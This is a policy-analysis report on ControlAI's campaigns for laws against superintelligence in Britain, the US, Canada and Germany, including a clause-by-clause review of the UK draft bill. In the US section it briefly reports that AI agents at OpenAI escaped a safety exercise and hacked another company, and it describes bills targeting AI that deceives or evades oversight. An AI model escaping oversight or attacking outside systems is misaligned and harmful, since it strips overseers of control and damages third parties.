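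Signatories voted to reject or weaken the bills about 25% of the time, compared with 37% for other deputies. But deputies who already liked the bills were more likely to sign, so the pledge may explain only part of the difference. Members of the same party tended to vote alike, and the pledge evidently had little effect on deputies whose party opposed the bills. About two-thirds of the Communist deputies in the sample had signed, and those signatories broke the pledge 11 times on average.

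### The nuclear weapons pledge

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) has a goal closer to ControlAI's, since both want a treaty banning a technology because it could kill enormous numbers of people. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize for its part in achieving this. Legislators who sign ICAN's parliamentary pledge commit "to work for the signature and ratification of this landmark treaty" by their own countries.

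More than a thousand legislators around the world have signed, including members of the Westminster and Scottish parliaments. The UK boycotted the treaty negotiations, and neither it nor any other country with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty. Successive Conservative and Labour governments have said that the UK needs a nuclear deterrent.

ICAN can publish signatories' names, but it would struggle to show that any of them had broken the pledge, because an MP can "work for" a treaty by asking one question a year. British ministers also sign treaties without needing a vote in Parliament first, so a signatory may never face a vote on the issue. MPs who backed an international ban on superintelligence would be in the same position until ministers decided to negotiate one.

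A pledge can fail even when its supporters win power, as happened in Australia. In 2018 Anthony Albanese persuaded the Australian Labor Party to promise to join the treaty once in government, and many Labor legislators signed ICAN's pledge. He became prime minister in 2022, but more than three years later Australia had still not signed the treaty. Australia is allied with the United States, which relies on nuclear weapons and opposes the treaty, and this makes joining much harder for a prime minister than it looked in opposition.

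Legislators did have some influence in the Netherlands. Under pressure from parliament, the country became the only NATO member to take part in the negotiations, though it then cast the only vote against the treaty.

### What made the difference

The table puts these campaigns beside ControlAI's statement as things stood at the end of August 2026.

| Pledge | What could test it | Cost of breaking it | Position of those in power | Result |
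|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big Ask motion | Nothing, since MPs did not promise a vote | Low | Government adopted the idea | Climate Change Act |
| Tuition fees | Any vote to raise fees | High for the party | Government proposed the increase | Fees rose |
| US tax pledge | Any vote to raise income tax rates | High, especially in Republican primaries | Republican leaders mostly agreed | Signatories in Congress mostly complied |
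| Czech anti-corruption pledge | Votes on nine named laws | Small | Parties were divided | Five laws passed |
| ICAN pledge in the UK | No vote | Low | Governments opposed | UK has not joined |
| ControlAI statement | No named bill or vote | Low | Government promised regulation but had no bill | No law |

Precise wording and a public voting record help people see whether legislators have kept their pledges. They don't by themselves secure a majority, as the students' union found, so legislators can keep a pledge without it producing a law. The Big Ask didn't bind legislators and had neither precise wording nor a public voting record, but it got most of what it wanted because the government took up its cause.

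Like the Big Ask's motion, ControlAI's statement commits its signatories to little. It is vaguer than the motion, which described a bill with annual targets. A parliamentarian who signed it could vote against every bill and amendment ControlAI supports without breaking a promise.

Voters are also unlikely to punish a signatory who does nothing. Most MPs signed in the middle of a parliament, when no voter was choosing between candidates. ControlAI's British mailing list had about 50,000 subscribers in May 2026, or about 77 per constituency. Even if all of them changed their vote because of AI, they could decide only a very close contest. The Big Ask and the People's Pledge worried party leaders because millions of voters already had opinions about climate change or Europe.

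The statement's main advantage is that it asks for something the governing party has already promised. Parties keep more of their promises than most people think. Royed, Thomson and colleagues (2017) studied over 20,000 election pledges in 12 countries and found that parties in government were highly likely to fulfil theirs. Parties that governed alone were the most likely to do so. Labour has a majority of its own, whereas the Liberal Democrats had to bargain with a larger partner that disagreed with them about fees.

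Governments also have an incentive to avoid visibly breaking a pledge. *Asymmetric Accountability* reports two survey experiments, with a total of 23,000 people, in which broken pledges often affected opinions of a government more than fulfilled ones did. But voters have to notice that a pledge was broken, and probably few people voted Labour in 2024 because of one line about AI models.

Pressure from abroad may matter more. *Promises Made, Promises Kept?* (Thomson and Schneider, 2026) gives the example of a British prime minister who vowed to cut net migration to the "tens of thousands" and could not, partly because EU rules allowed free movement. Most of the companies that binding regulation would affect are American, and Britain wants their investment and the US government's goodwill. As with Australia and the nuclear treaty, politicians who made a promise easily in opposition could find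 it hard to keep in office.

To get a ban, ControlAI would need ministers to adopt a new policy, as Friends of the Earth needed them to in 2006. But it doesn't have a comparable public following, and no rival party leader is demanding a ban.

ControlAI could ask for a promise that is easier to check. The Czech coalition got most of the future parliament to commit to nine named laws by approaching candidates just before an election, when they might have lost votes by refusing. ControlAI could do the same before the next British election, with a pledge to vote for a specific bill at second reading. Far fewer candidates might sign, since corruption was already a national scandal in the Czech Republic and superintelligence is still unfamiliar to most British voters. An election would also remove some of the existing signatories. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs,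 but had 49 after the 2024 election. ControlAI's MPs come from more parties, but more than half are Labour, so the campaign would lose many of its supporters if Labour did badly, whether or not they had kept their word.

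## Campaigns in the United States, Canada, Germany and elsewhere

A British ban could not stop an American or Chinese company from building superintelligence, so ControlAI also briefs legislators in the United States, Canada and Germany. In those countries it openly asks for a prohibition, although its British statement does not. A larger organisation had already put the same demand to the public in October 2025.

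### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. According to a short preface, the aim is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. In 2023, the Center for AI Safety had tried to create similar common knowledge of how many were concerned about the risk of extinction from AI.

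The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had signed that earlier statement. None of the three was among the initial signatories of the new one, which proposes a ban on superintelligence, a technology that leading AI companies say they want to build.

The two conditions make the ban easier to support, because someone who hopes for superintelligence one day can sign without giving up on it. But the statement does not specify who would decide when scientists agree or the public consents. Scientists would have to reach a consensus about a system that nobody had yet built. The ban would in practice be permanent if a few prominent sceptics could block that consensus, and it might not last long if a government could appoint a friendly panel to declare one. It is also unclear whose public must consent, though a system built in California could endanger Kenyans as much as Californians.

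*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and former Irish president Mary Robinson among the first signatories. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, also signed. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) opened with the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. That breadth helps a campaign that wants to avoid a partisan split, but hardly any of the signatories are legislators.

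Published counts of the statement's signatures conflict. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 on the first day, 22 October. The Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) reported over 65,000 by 3 November. The German branch of PauseAI put the figure above 130,000 in March 2026 in *Wir können den KI-Kontrollverlust noch verhindern*, and the Future of Life Institute's list of open letters showed 134,015 in June. The statement's own website still showed 71,390 in late July, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. That total would fit early November 2025, so the website was probably out of date and 134,015 is the best recent count. This is modest for a worldwide appeal, and smaller than the number of people who wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask in Britain alone.

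### The United States

lgonza and a co-author report that ControlAI briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months to May 2026, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees. That is about 3% of Congress's 535 voting members and roughly one office in six. Meetings with staff matter more in Washington than at Westminster because a member of the House can employ up to 18 permanent staff, some of whom specialise in policy and help write bills.

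The US briefings have not produced a public list of supporters like the British one. In August 2026 ControlAI's home page gave totals for Britain and Canada but none for the US, where it had been circulating a draft bill instead. Miotti writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI shared the draft with offices in both parties, and that the bill would prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development for defence and competitiveness to continue. He also quotes Vice President J.D. Vance telling AI companies that "if you're building Frankenstein, stop".

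The bill that reached the public came from the left and goes further. Bernie Sanders, an independent senator who sits with the Democrats, and Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. In July, AI agents at OpenAI had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, an attack Sanders referred to in his announcement, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The sponsors also pointed out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to stop or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to those promises.

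They published the full text on 23 September. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* gives the most detail on how it would work:

- Nobody could develop or deploy superintelligence, which the sponsors define, roughly, as AI that exceeds people at most tasks or could destroy or disempower humanity.
- Companies would have to pause development of the most powerful AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and had written safety rules.
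- After that, they would need a federal charter to build advanced AI and federal approval to release it. Regulators would have full access to their systems, staff and facilities.
- The bill would also ban AI that builds better AI, helps design nuclear or biological weapons, deceives people or tries to escape oversight.
- Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and have to surrender their technology for destruction.

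*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, compares the prison terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The act would also make it American policy to prevent superintelligence everywhere, through treaties, work with allies and export controls.

The pause would have the most immediate effect because it would halt work on new models at every leading American company. A ban on superintelligence would not affect today's products if superintelligence does not exist yet. The length of the pause would depend on how quickly the government could set up a department, so a president or Congress that wanted a longer pause could delay staffing or funding the department. Casar assured voters that "no one is coming to take away your ChatGPT", and the pause seems aimed at new systems rather than existing ones.

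ControlAI advised on the bill, according to Mynet's Turkish news report *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*. But ControlAI's own draft does not propose the bill's pause. Miotti contrasts that draft with plans to slow all AI, partly because he wants support from people who care about American military and economic strength. Sanders, however, blames "AI oligarchs" and calls for a halt. He and Casar also told reporters that the bill should be a top priority for Democrats if they win back Congress in the November midterms, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. It can be difficult to win Republican support for a cause that begins as a Democratic priority, though Bannon's signature on the October statement suggests that some of Trump's supporters might listen.

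Some current employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, said that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe". The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports these statements but describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Congress with a Republican majority.

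### Committees, the White House and campaign money

In a press release of 23 September, Sanders and Casar say they introduced the bill that day. The text, which appears in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, gives no bill number or committee. A new Senate bill normally goes to a committee, whose chair decides whether it gets a hearing or a vote. This one would probably go to the Commerce Committee, which received the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), another Sanders bill, in March.

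The Commerce Committee also has an older bill that mentions superintelligence, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. According to Congress Docket's summary, its definitions cover superintelligence, "scheming behavior" and any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bill would create a federal testing programme and fine companies at least $1 million a day for breaking the rules, but it would not ban superintelligence. Only one of the committee's 28 members had cosponsored it, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no action after the day it arrived. A progressive bill for a ban will have more trouble, since even this bipartisan bill for testing has stalled there.

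Committee power affects which legislators ControlAI should brief. At Westminster, any MP can question a minister or sponsor an amendment, so any supporter is useful. In Congress, one committee chair can help or hurt a bill more than dozens of members outside the committee. Even well-connected members need their leaders' help. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up several pending AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

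Two of the House's bipartisan AI bills are milder and would leave superintelligence legal. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, want to require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte want independent audits and a government power to intervene when a model poses a catastrophic risk. lgonza and the co-author say Lieu was the only sitting legislator in the world to have signed a statement on AI extinction risk before the British campaign began. He later introduced a bill of his own, as ControlAI hopes its signatories will do.

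A president can veto what Congress passes, and Trump opposes even rules much weaker than a ban. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly, "We will only encourage superintelligence." He seems to have meant AI in general, since in the same speech he said government documents would replace the word "artificial" with "super". But he also rejected international regulation, and he has called the warnings about AI taking over a hoax. His administration's main measure on the most powerful models is a June executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share them with the government before release.

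American legislators are less afraid of their whips than British ones, because they win their own primaries and raise their own money. This makes them freer to back an unusual cause, but also more exposed to anyone who can pay for advertisements. In August 2025, AI investors and executives, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, launched a group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Groups like this face no legal limit on independent spending. A British candidate can spend only about £20,000 in the last weeks of a general election campaign, and Canada bans companies from donating to federal parties and candidates. ControlAI's argument that signing carries little political risk is therefore weakest in the US, where a member who signs could attract an opponent backed by millions of dollars.

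### Canada

ControlAI has met a far larger share of legislators in Canada than in Britain. Samuel Buteau, who leads the Canadian campaign, used to be a safety scientist at Mila, the Quebec AI institute, where he worked with Bengio. lgonza and the co-author credit one member of staff with meeting 100 legislators in about nine months. ControlAI later raised the figure to more than 120, and says that Buteau briefed 34 of them in February 2026. Canada's parliament has 343 MPs and 105 senators when full, so the campaign had met more than a quarter of its members, compared with fewer than one in ten legislators in Britain.

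The Canadian campaign went public in early June 2026. The statement published by ControlAI says that preventing superintelligence "at home and abroad" must be a national security priority and that Canada should negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. The statement doesn't ask for a Canadian law. It also claims that experts have warned of "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war", which overstates the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*. The British text reports the 2023 statement correctly.

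ControlAI announced the support of 33 legislators. Its list names 12 of them individually, besides Martin Champoux, who signed "on behalf of the MPs of Bloc Québécois", a party that wants Quebec to leave Canada. The Bloc won 22 seats in 2025, but one of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, is listed separately as an independent. That would leave 21 Bloc MPs, who with the 12 others make 33, so nearly two-thirds of the total seems to come from a single decision by one party.

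A party that signs as a group is more likely to vote as a group, so the Bloc's support may be firmer than 21 separate signatures. But a group signature is weaker evidence of what each MP thinks, and the party's leaders could withdraw the support all at once.

Three of the other 12 are Liberals from the governing party: Steven Guilbeault, Jonathan Wilkinson and Judy Sgro, all former cabinet ministers. Four are Conservative MPs, including Arnold Viersen and Cathay Wagantall. Four are senators, who are appointed and in most cases sit outside the parties, which makes signing easier for them, as it is for British peers. AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI* names three more senators. As in Britain, nobody on the list appears to have been a minister when they signed.

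Canadian party discipline is at least as strict as Britain's, but committees give individual MPs some independence. The House ethics committee, which an opposition MP chairs, decided in September 2025 to study the challenges of AI. It heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, who both also work with ControlAI. It later heard from Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and Malo Bourgon of MIRI. ControlAI's staff have testified to four committees in all. One was a Senate of Canada committee, where Leahy appeared in April 2026 as ControlAI's United States director.

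Andrea Miotti says that ControlAI's work led to the hearings. Its briefings began at about the same time as the ethics committee's study, so they may have influenced the choice of witnesses more than the decision to study AI. At a hearing, unlike a private briefing, MPs from every party hear the same argument in public and can test it. Luc Thériault, a Bloc MP, told Leahy and Alfour that their presentations were compelling, then asked about people who would call them "alarmist rhetoric" and think there was plenty of time, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. At Bourgon's hearing, Thériault said he had been struck by how people could lose control of AI. His party later signed as a group. Perhaps the hearings helped to persuade it, though nobody in the party appears to have explained the decision publicly.

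The Canadian government has not taken up the request for a treaty. It published its national AI strategy on 4 June, days after the campaign's launch. The NDP (2026), a left-wing opposition party, complained that the strategy was "heavy on hype" and ignored the consequences for workers. Ministers also introduced Bill C-34, which would require companies to run their AI chatbots responsibly, as rdnewsnow's *AI safety advocates say bill a good ‘first step’ on regulation* (2026) describes. Neither the strategy nor the bill deals with superintelligence.

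Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not answer directly when asked in September whether AI posed an existential risk. "We take all the risks seriously," he said, pointing to the $50 million that the strategy gave Canada's AI Safety Institute. He also announced that Canada and Germany would put up to $300 million into LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to design AI that is safe from the start. The prime minister, Mark Carney, came a little closer to what the campaign wants by calling for a global "technology stability board" modelled on the Financial Stability Board, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). The Financial Stability Board coordinates national regulators but can't give them binding orders, so a similar body for AI could watch for dangerous systems and recommend rules but could not prohibit anything.

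### Germany and the European Union

ControlAI's German campaign had barely started in the spring of 2026. Its statement is almost identical to the Canadian one. In April, ControlAI's page for Germany still contained the words "Canada should negotiate", followed by instructions for members of the House of Lords. The page listed one supporter, Matthias Mieves, a Social Democrat in the 630-member Bundestag. ControlAI reported no total for Germany in August.

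A single supporter in the Bundestag can do less than one in the British Parliament. Alex Sobel could introduce his bill alone, but a bill from Bundestag members needs the backing of a parliamentary party or of 5% of members, which is 32 people. The parties also decide most votes in advance. ControlAI would therefore do better to win over a party's specialists on digital policy and security than to recruit individual members across the Bundestag.

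The statements for different countries ask for different things:

| Text | What its supporters ask for | Latest count |
|---|---|---|
| ControlAI's UK statement | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | 125 legislators (May 2026) |
| ControlAI's Canadian statement | An international ban | 33 legislators (June 2026) |
| ControlAI's German statement | An international ban | 1 legislator (April 2026) |
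| Statement on Superintelligence | A ban until scientists and the public agree to lift it | 134,015 people (June 2026) |

In Britain, ControlAI could hold the government to a manifesto promise of regulation, but it had no such promise to use in Canada. It did have more than 100 British supporters to cite to Canadians by 2026, whereas it had started in Britain without any foreign supporters. Although an international ban may sound more radical than binding regulation, it is in one respect a smaller commitment for a Canadian MP, because it would impose nothing on Canadian companies until other countries had agreed to the same terms.

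The Canadian results are the first hint of how many legislators ControlAI loses by asking for a ban. About half of the British politicians it briefed signed the milder statement. In Canada, 33 supporters out of 120 people briefed would be a little over a quarter, or only one in ten without the Bloc's collective signature. But Buteau had given most of his briefings before the statement was public, while British supporters signed over a period of 16 months. The gap might shrink as ControlAI goes back to people it has already met.

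PauseAI's proposal for Germany is more detailed than ControlAI's. PauseAI Germany's *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (2026), listed in the Bundestag's lobby register, calls for a ban under international law, with the same two conditions for lifting it as the October statement. An international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would approve large training runs. PauseAI wants Germany to press for this in the EU and the UN, and on its website it suggests a draft treaty by MIRI as a starting point.

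Alfour told the House of Commons of Canada that ControlAI had engaged lawmakers in the EU, but the organisation has not published a statement for them or a list of supporters. Support from members of the European Parliament would be of limited use anyway, because only the European Commission can normally propose EU laws. In September 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, offered to work with Canada, Britain and others on testing models, verification and early warning. She also planned to invite the leading AI companies to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to slow down. A treaty would need reliable verification, but she did not propose a treaty or a ban.

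ControlAI plans to establish a presence in the rest of the G7, according to its *2025 Impact report*. This would add France, Italy and Japan, but not China, which is not a G7 member.

### What if rival countries carry on?

Opponents of a national ban argue that it would only change who builds superintelligence. If the United States stopped and China did not, Americans would lose their lead and still face the danger. Companies make the same argument about each other. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, said that even worried developers are afraid to slow down in case their competitors forge ahead, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*.

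Miotti accepts much of this. He told reporters that a national law does not solve the problem of superintelligence developed elsewhere, and he wants any American ban to be paired with efforts to prevent its development abroad, starting with bilateral agreements. On China, he mainly argues that superintelligence would threaten every country, including the one that built it. On this view, no country gains by building it first, so rivals share an interest in ending the race.

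Whether they do depends on how dangerous they think it is. Suppose two rival countries could each build superintelligence, and each scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 100. Losing control of it scores 0 for both, whoever built it. If neither builds it, each scores 60. A country that builds it first and keeps control scores 100, and its rival scores 20. If both try, each has an even chance of being first. These are the average scores for one of the countries:

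| Chance of losing control | This country | Score if the rival stops | Score if the rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Stops | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | Builds | 90 | 54 |
| 50% | Stops | 60 | 10 |
| 50% | Builds | 50 | 30 |

When the chance of losing control is 10%, a country scores higher by building, whatever its rival does. Both countries therefore build and score 54, although they would each score 60 if both stopped. A treaty would be fragile because each country would gain by cheating. When the chance is 50%, a country prefers to stop if its rival also stops, so it has no reason to cheat. But it will still build if it expects its rival to build.

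The scores are invented, and a country that was happier with the world as it is would want to stop at a much lower risk. But the example shows why ControlAI works so hard to persuade governments of the danger before asking them for a treaty. It also lends some support to the opponents' argument about a country that stops alone. Even a government that is terrified of superintelligence needs a way to check that its rivals have stopped, which is presumably why the Canadian statement includes the words "but verify".

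Leahy told the ethics committee that rivals had managed to agree before. In 1987, he said, the United States and the Soviet Union signed both a landmark nuclear treaty and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, according to openparliament.ca. The Montreal Protocol is the more encouraging example because nearly every country eventually kept to it. However, chemical companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, and nobody expected the chemicals to bring world dominance. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

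Sanders and Casar want similar leverage from export controls. The most advanced AI needs chips that American companies design and a few allied countries help to make, so the US could slow a rival that refused to sign. Britain and Canada could not do this alone. But export controls might also convince China that the real aim was to keep it behind, which would give it more reason to make its own chips and less reason to trust an inspection regime.

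Some of America's allies already suspect the companies of this. After the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, the French finance minister, Roland Lescure, said that the leaders wanted everyone behind them to slow down "so they can stay in first place". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused them of trying to "pull up the ladder". This is a strong objection to a slowdown in which everybody keeps their position, but a weaker one to a ban on superintelligence, which would stop the leaders at a fixed limit and let everyone else catch up. French or Canadian companies would still need to trust that the limit applied to companies in California.

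Somebody also has to start the negotiations. According to openparliament.ca, a Canadian MP asked Bourgon which forum would be suitable, and he mentioned the UN and the OECD but wasn't sure that either was best. In the 1990s Canada led the talks on a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. About 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China never did. The landmine treaty has saved many lives without them, but a superintelligence treaty without the United States and China would not cover the two countries most likely to build superintelligence.

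## The September 2026 bill and the problem of defining superintelligence in law

Alex Sobel's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make it a crime to develop superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek a treaty banning it everywhere. ControlAI wrote the bill with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. They had to define something nobody has built, precisely enough for a jury to decide whether a defendant had tried to build it. They defined superintelligence by the damage it could do to the state. The bill would also restrict the computing power, AI skills and research that might lead to it.

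The clause numbers and wording below come from ControlAI's draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which predates the bill's introduction on 8 September, so the version MPs would debate at second reading could differ. The wording had probably changed by September, since Pinsent Masons and Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes law firms' articles, both quote clause 3 with "capability" where the draft has "capabilities". That change makes no difference, but other parts of the draft needed correcting. Clause 20, for example, sets a penalty for an offence under clause 13(7), but the offence is in clause 13(9).

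### Superintelligence as a threat to the state

Clause 2 defines an AI system as one that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. That covers nearly anything that learns from data, including spam filters. Mondaq notes that no definition of AI is universally accepted. A submission published by UK Parliament, which proposed its own AI amendments, used the term "autonomous or adaptive ML systems" (ML is machine learning) instead, because it leaves out AI that poses no additional threat. The breadth of clause 2 does little harm by itself because the main offences depend on narrower definitions.

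Clause 3 contains the most important definition. An AI system is an "ASI system" if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention intelligence or compare the system with people, so courts wouldn't have to decide what intelligence is. Its focus on national security also gives ministers a reason to support the bill even if they find extinction far-fetched.

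Whether a system meets the definition depends on the authorities as well as on the AI. Suppose a model cannot get into police computers in March, but in June the police install a faulty program that lets it in. The model may now be an ASI system, although nobody has changed it. Its developer could not have discovered this by examining the model.

Clause 3 also does not require the system to act by itself. A sufficiently powerful tool could therefore meet the definition in Sobel's bill, although he told MPs that superintelligence would be "an entity in its own right" rather than a tool. An AI that helped a foreign spy agency paralyse the police might qualify even if the agency's officers chose every target. The bill's precursor skills, by contrast, count only if a system can use them independently, so a system could legally be a superintelligence without having any of them.

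As written, the bill would ban some very powerful cyber-weapons operated by people, along with superintelligence. The drafters may have intended this, since an attack would be just as damaging with a person in charge. If they didn't, they could add the word "independently" to clause 3.

### Computing power, skills and research goals

The bill sorts precursors into resources, skills and "accelerants", which are research goals that would bring superintelligence closer.

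Compute, the capacity to run calculations on chips designed for AI, is the only resource that the bill itself requires the government to regulate. Under clause 12, the Home Secretary would choose which suppliers to regulate, giving priority to the largest. These suppliers would have to record who their customers were, how much compute each received and, as far as they knew, what it was for. Any supplier, regulated or not, would have to report a suspicion that a customer was breaking the law, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The bill sets no limit on how much compute a developer may use and does not require a licence, although Leticia García Martínez said in 2025 that ControlAI wanted a licensing regime.

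Clause 5 lists four skills:

- Cyber-attack is the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems.
- Human manipulation is the ability to get people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm to themselves or others, or that endanger public safety, public health or national security. Persuading someone to express an opinion does not count if human rights law protects the expression.
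- Financial acquisition is the ability to obtain or control enough money or credit to buy equipment, services or staff.
- High-risk technology development is the ability to design, make, modify or procure things such as biological weapons, nuclear weapons and dangerous robots.

A system has one of these skills independently if people play only a nominal part, or just supply things and carry out tasks at its direction. An AI that hired a courier to deliver chemicals would still be acting independently, because the courier would not be in control.

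The only accelerant in the draft is automated AI research (clause 6). The Home Secretary could add other skills and accelerants if both Houses approved.

None of the skills or accelerants has legal effect until the Home Secretary specifies it in regulations. Under the draft, she "must" do so for the four skills and automated research, but there is no deadline. A government that disliked the Act could delay, and much of the Act would have no effect until the government made the regulations, either by choice or under a court order.

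Clause 13 would also require the Home Secretary to write rules on how developers must avoid a "material improvement" in any of the skills. For example, developers would have to filter dangerous material out of their training data and make sure that training did not reward a model for hacking. An improvement is material if an expert would see it as a "meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" for that skill.

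This test compares a system only with its own earlier performance, not with what other systems can do. Suppose a start-up's model succeeds in 2% of a set of break-in tests, and an update raises that to 8%. An expert could reasonably call the fourfold increase meaningful, even if models already on sale passed 60% of the same tests and the update therefore brought superintelligence no closer. The regulations could set thresholds, but under clause 13(3) these would only be evidence of a material improvement, so a developer who stayed below them could not be sure of having obeyed the law.

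The rules would also have to cover abilities that are harmless in themselves but carry over to a precursor skill. Programming is an obvious candidate, because a model that can find software bugs to fix can usually find bugs to exploit. Nearly every large AI company is trying to improve its models' programming, so this part of clause 13 could affect more work than any other.

The bill includes some protection against excessive rules. The Home Secretary would have to keep the burden on each developer proportionate to the risk. She would also have to give Parliament a written assessment of why the precautions were adequate and no stricter than necessary, and review it at least every six months. However, the rules would take effect unless either House voted to reject them, which very rarely happens, and breaking them would be a crime.

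### Intent, recklessness and punishment

Clause 7 sets out two ways of committing the main offence. One is to intentionally do something designed to develop superintelligence or to "facilitate" its development. Facilitating includes any activity designed to materially improve a precursor skill. An engineer who trained a model to break into computers could therefore be guilty without wanting to build superintelligence or coming close to it. It would be no defence that the engineer hoped to do good, had followed a voluntary safety code or was mainly researching something else.

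The other way is recklessness. Under clause 8, the prosecution must prove a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or facilitate its development. It must also prove that the defendant either did not properly consider the risk or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. But if the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court presumes that the risk was substantial. The draft leaves unclear whether a defendant could challenge that presumption with evidence. British courts have sometimes softened similar presumptions to protect the right to a fair trial, and they might do so here.

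The presumption is awkward for honest developers because they often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training. A company might try to improve a model's programming and find that it had also become much better at hacking. The test result would establish the substantial risk. Following the Home Secretary's precautions would help the company show that it had acted reasonably, but would not guarantee an acquittal, since the court must also consider whether the company ignored warnings or test results. A clearer law would protect any developer who had followed the official precautions and stopped when a test went badly.

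ControlAI's draft deals with part of this problem by requiring a self-reporting scheme, so that fear of prosecution doesn't deter people from reporting accidents. The scheme could protect only developers who had taken the prescribed measures. The timing seems backwards, because the offences would come into force three months after royal assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme.

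Clause 9 makes it a separate offence to deploy or operate an ASI system. Under clause 17, the maximum sentence for an individual for any of these offences is life imprisonment, compared with 20 years in the American bill. A court could fine a company £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, which is the same formula as in the Online Safety Act 2023. If a company with a turnover of £3.65 billion a year kept committing the offence, the court could fine it £365 million, plus up to £500,000 for each further day.

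The percentage applies to the turnover of the "person" who committed the offence, and the draft has no rule for combining the turnover of companies in a group. A subsidiary with little turnover would face a maximum of £18 million, plus a small daily fine, however large its parent company was. Prosecutors might also charge the parent if it had directed the work. A new company with billions from investors but no sales would also face only £18 million, so prison would probably frighten its directors more than the fine.

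Courts would also have to confiscate the models, data, code and equipment involved, and order them destroyed unless investigators needed them. The draft makes no exception for equipment that belongs to somebody else, so a cloud company that had innocently rented out its computers might have to argue in court to get them back.

Under clause 22, anyone who is partly responsible for a company's offence, or takes part in the activities behind it, is treated as having committed it too. Individuals can escape conviction only by showing that they did not intend to take part, could not reasonably have known, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who knew about the work would be as guilty as the chief executive, although the court would have to consider each person's role when sentencing.

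Some of this harshness follows from the kind of harm the drafters want to prevent. Pinsent Masons report that a legal taskforce found many situations in which English private law already makes businesses liable for harm caused by AI, even unintentional harm. But courts award compensation after the harm has happened, which would be too late if superintelligence could overpower the state.

### Inspections, emergency orders and the duty to seek a treaty

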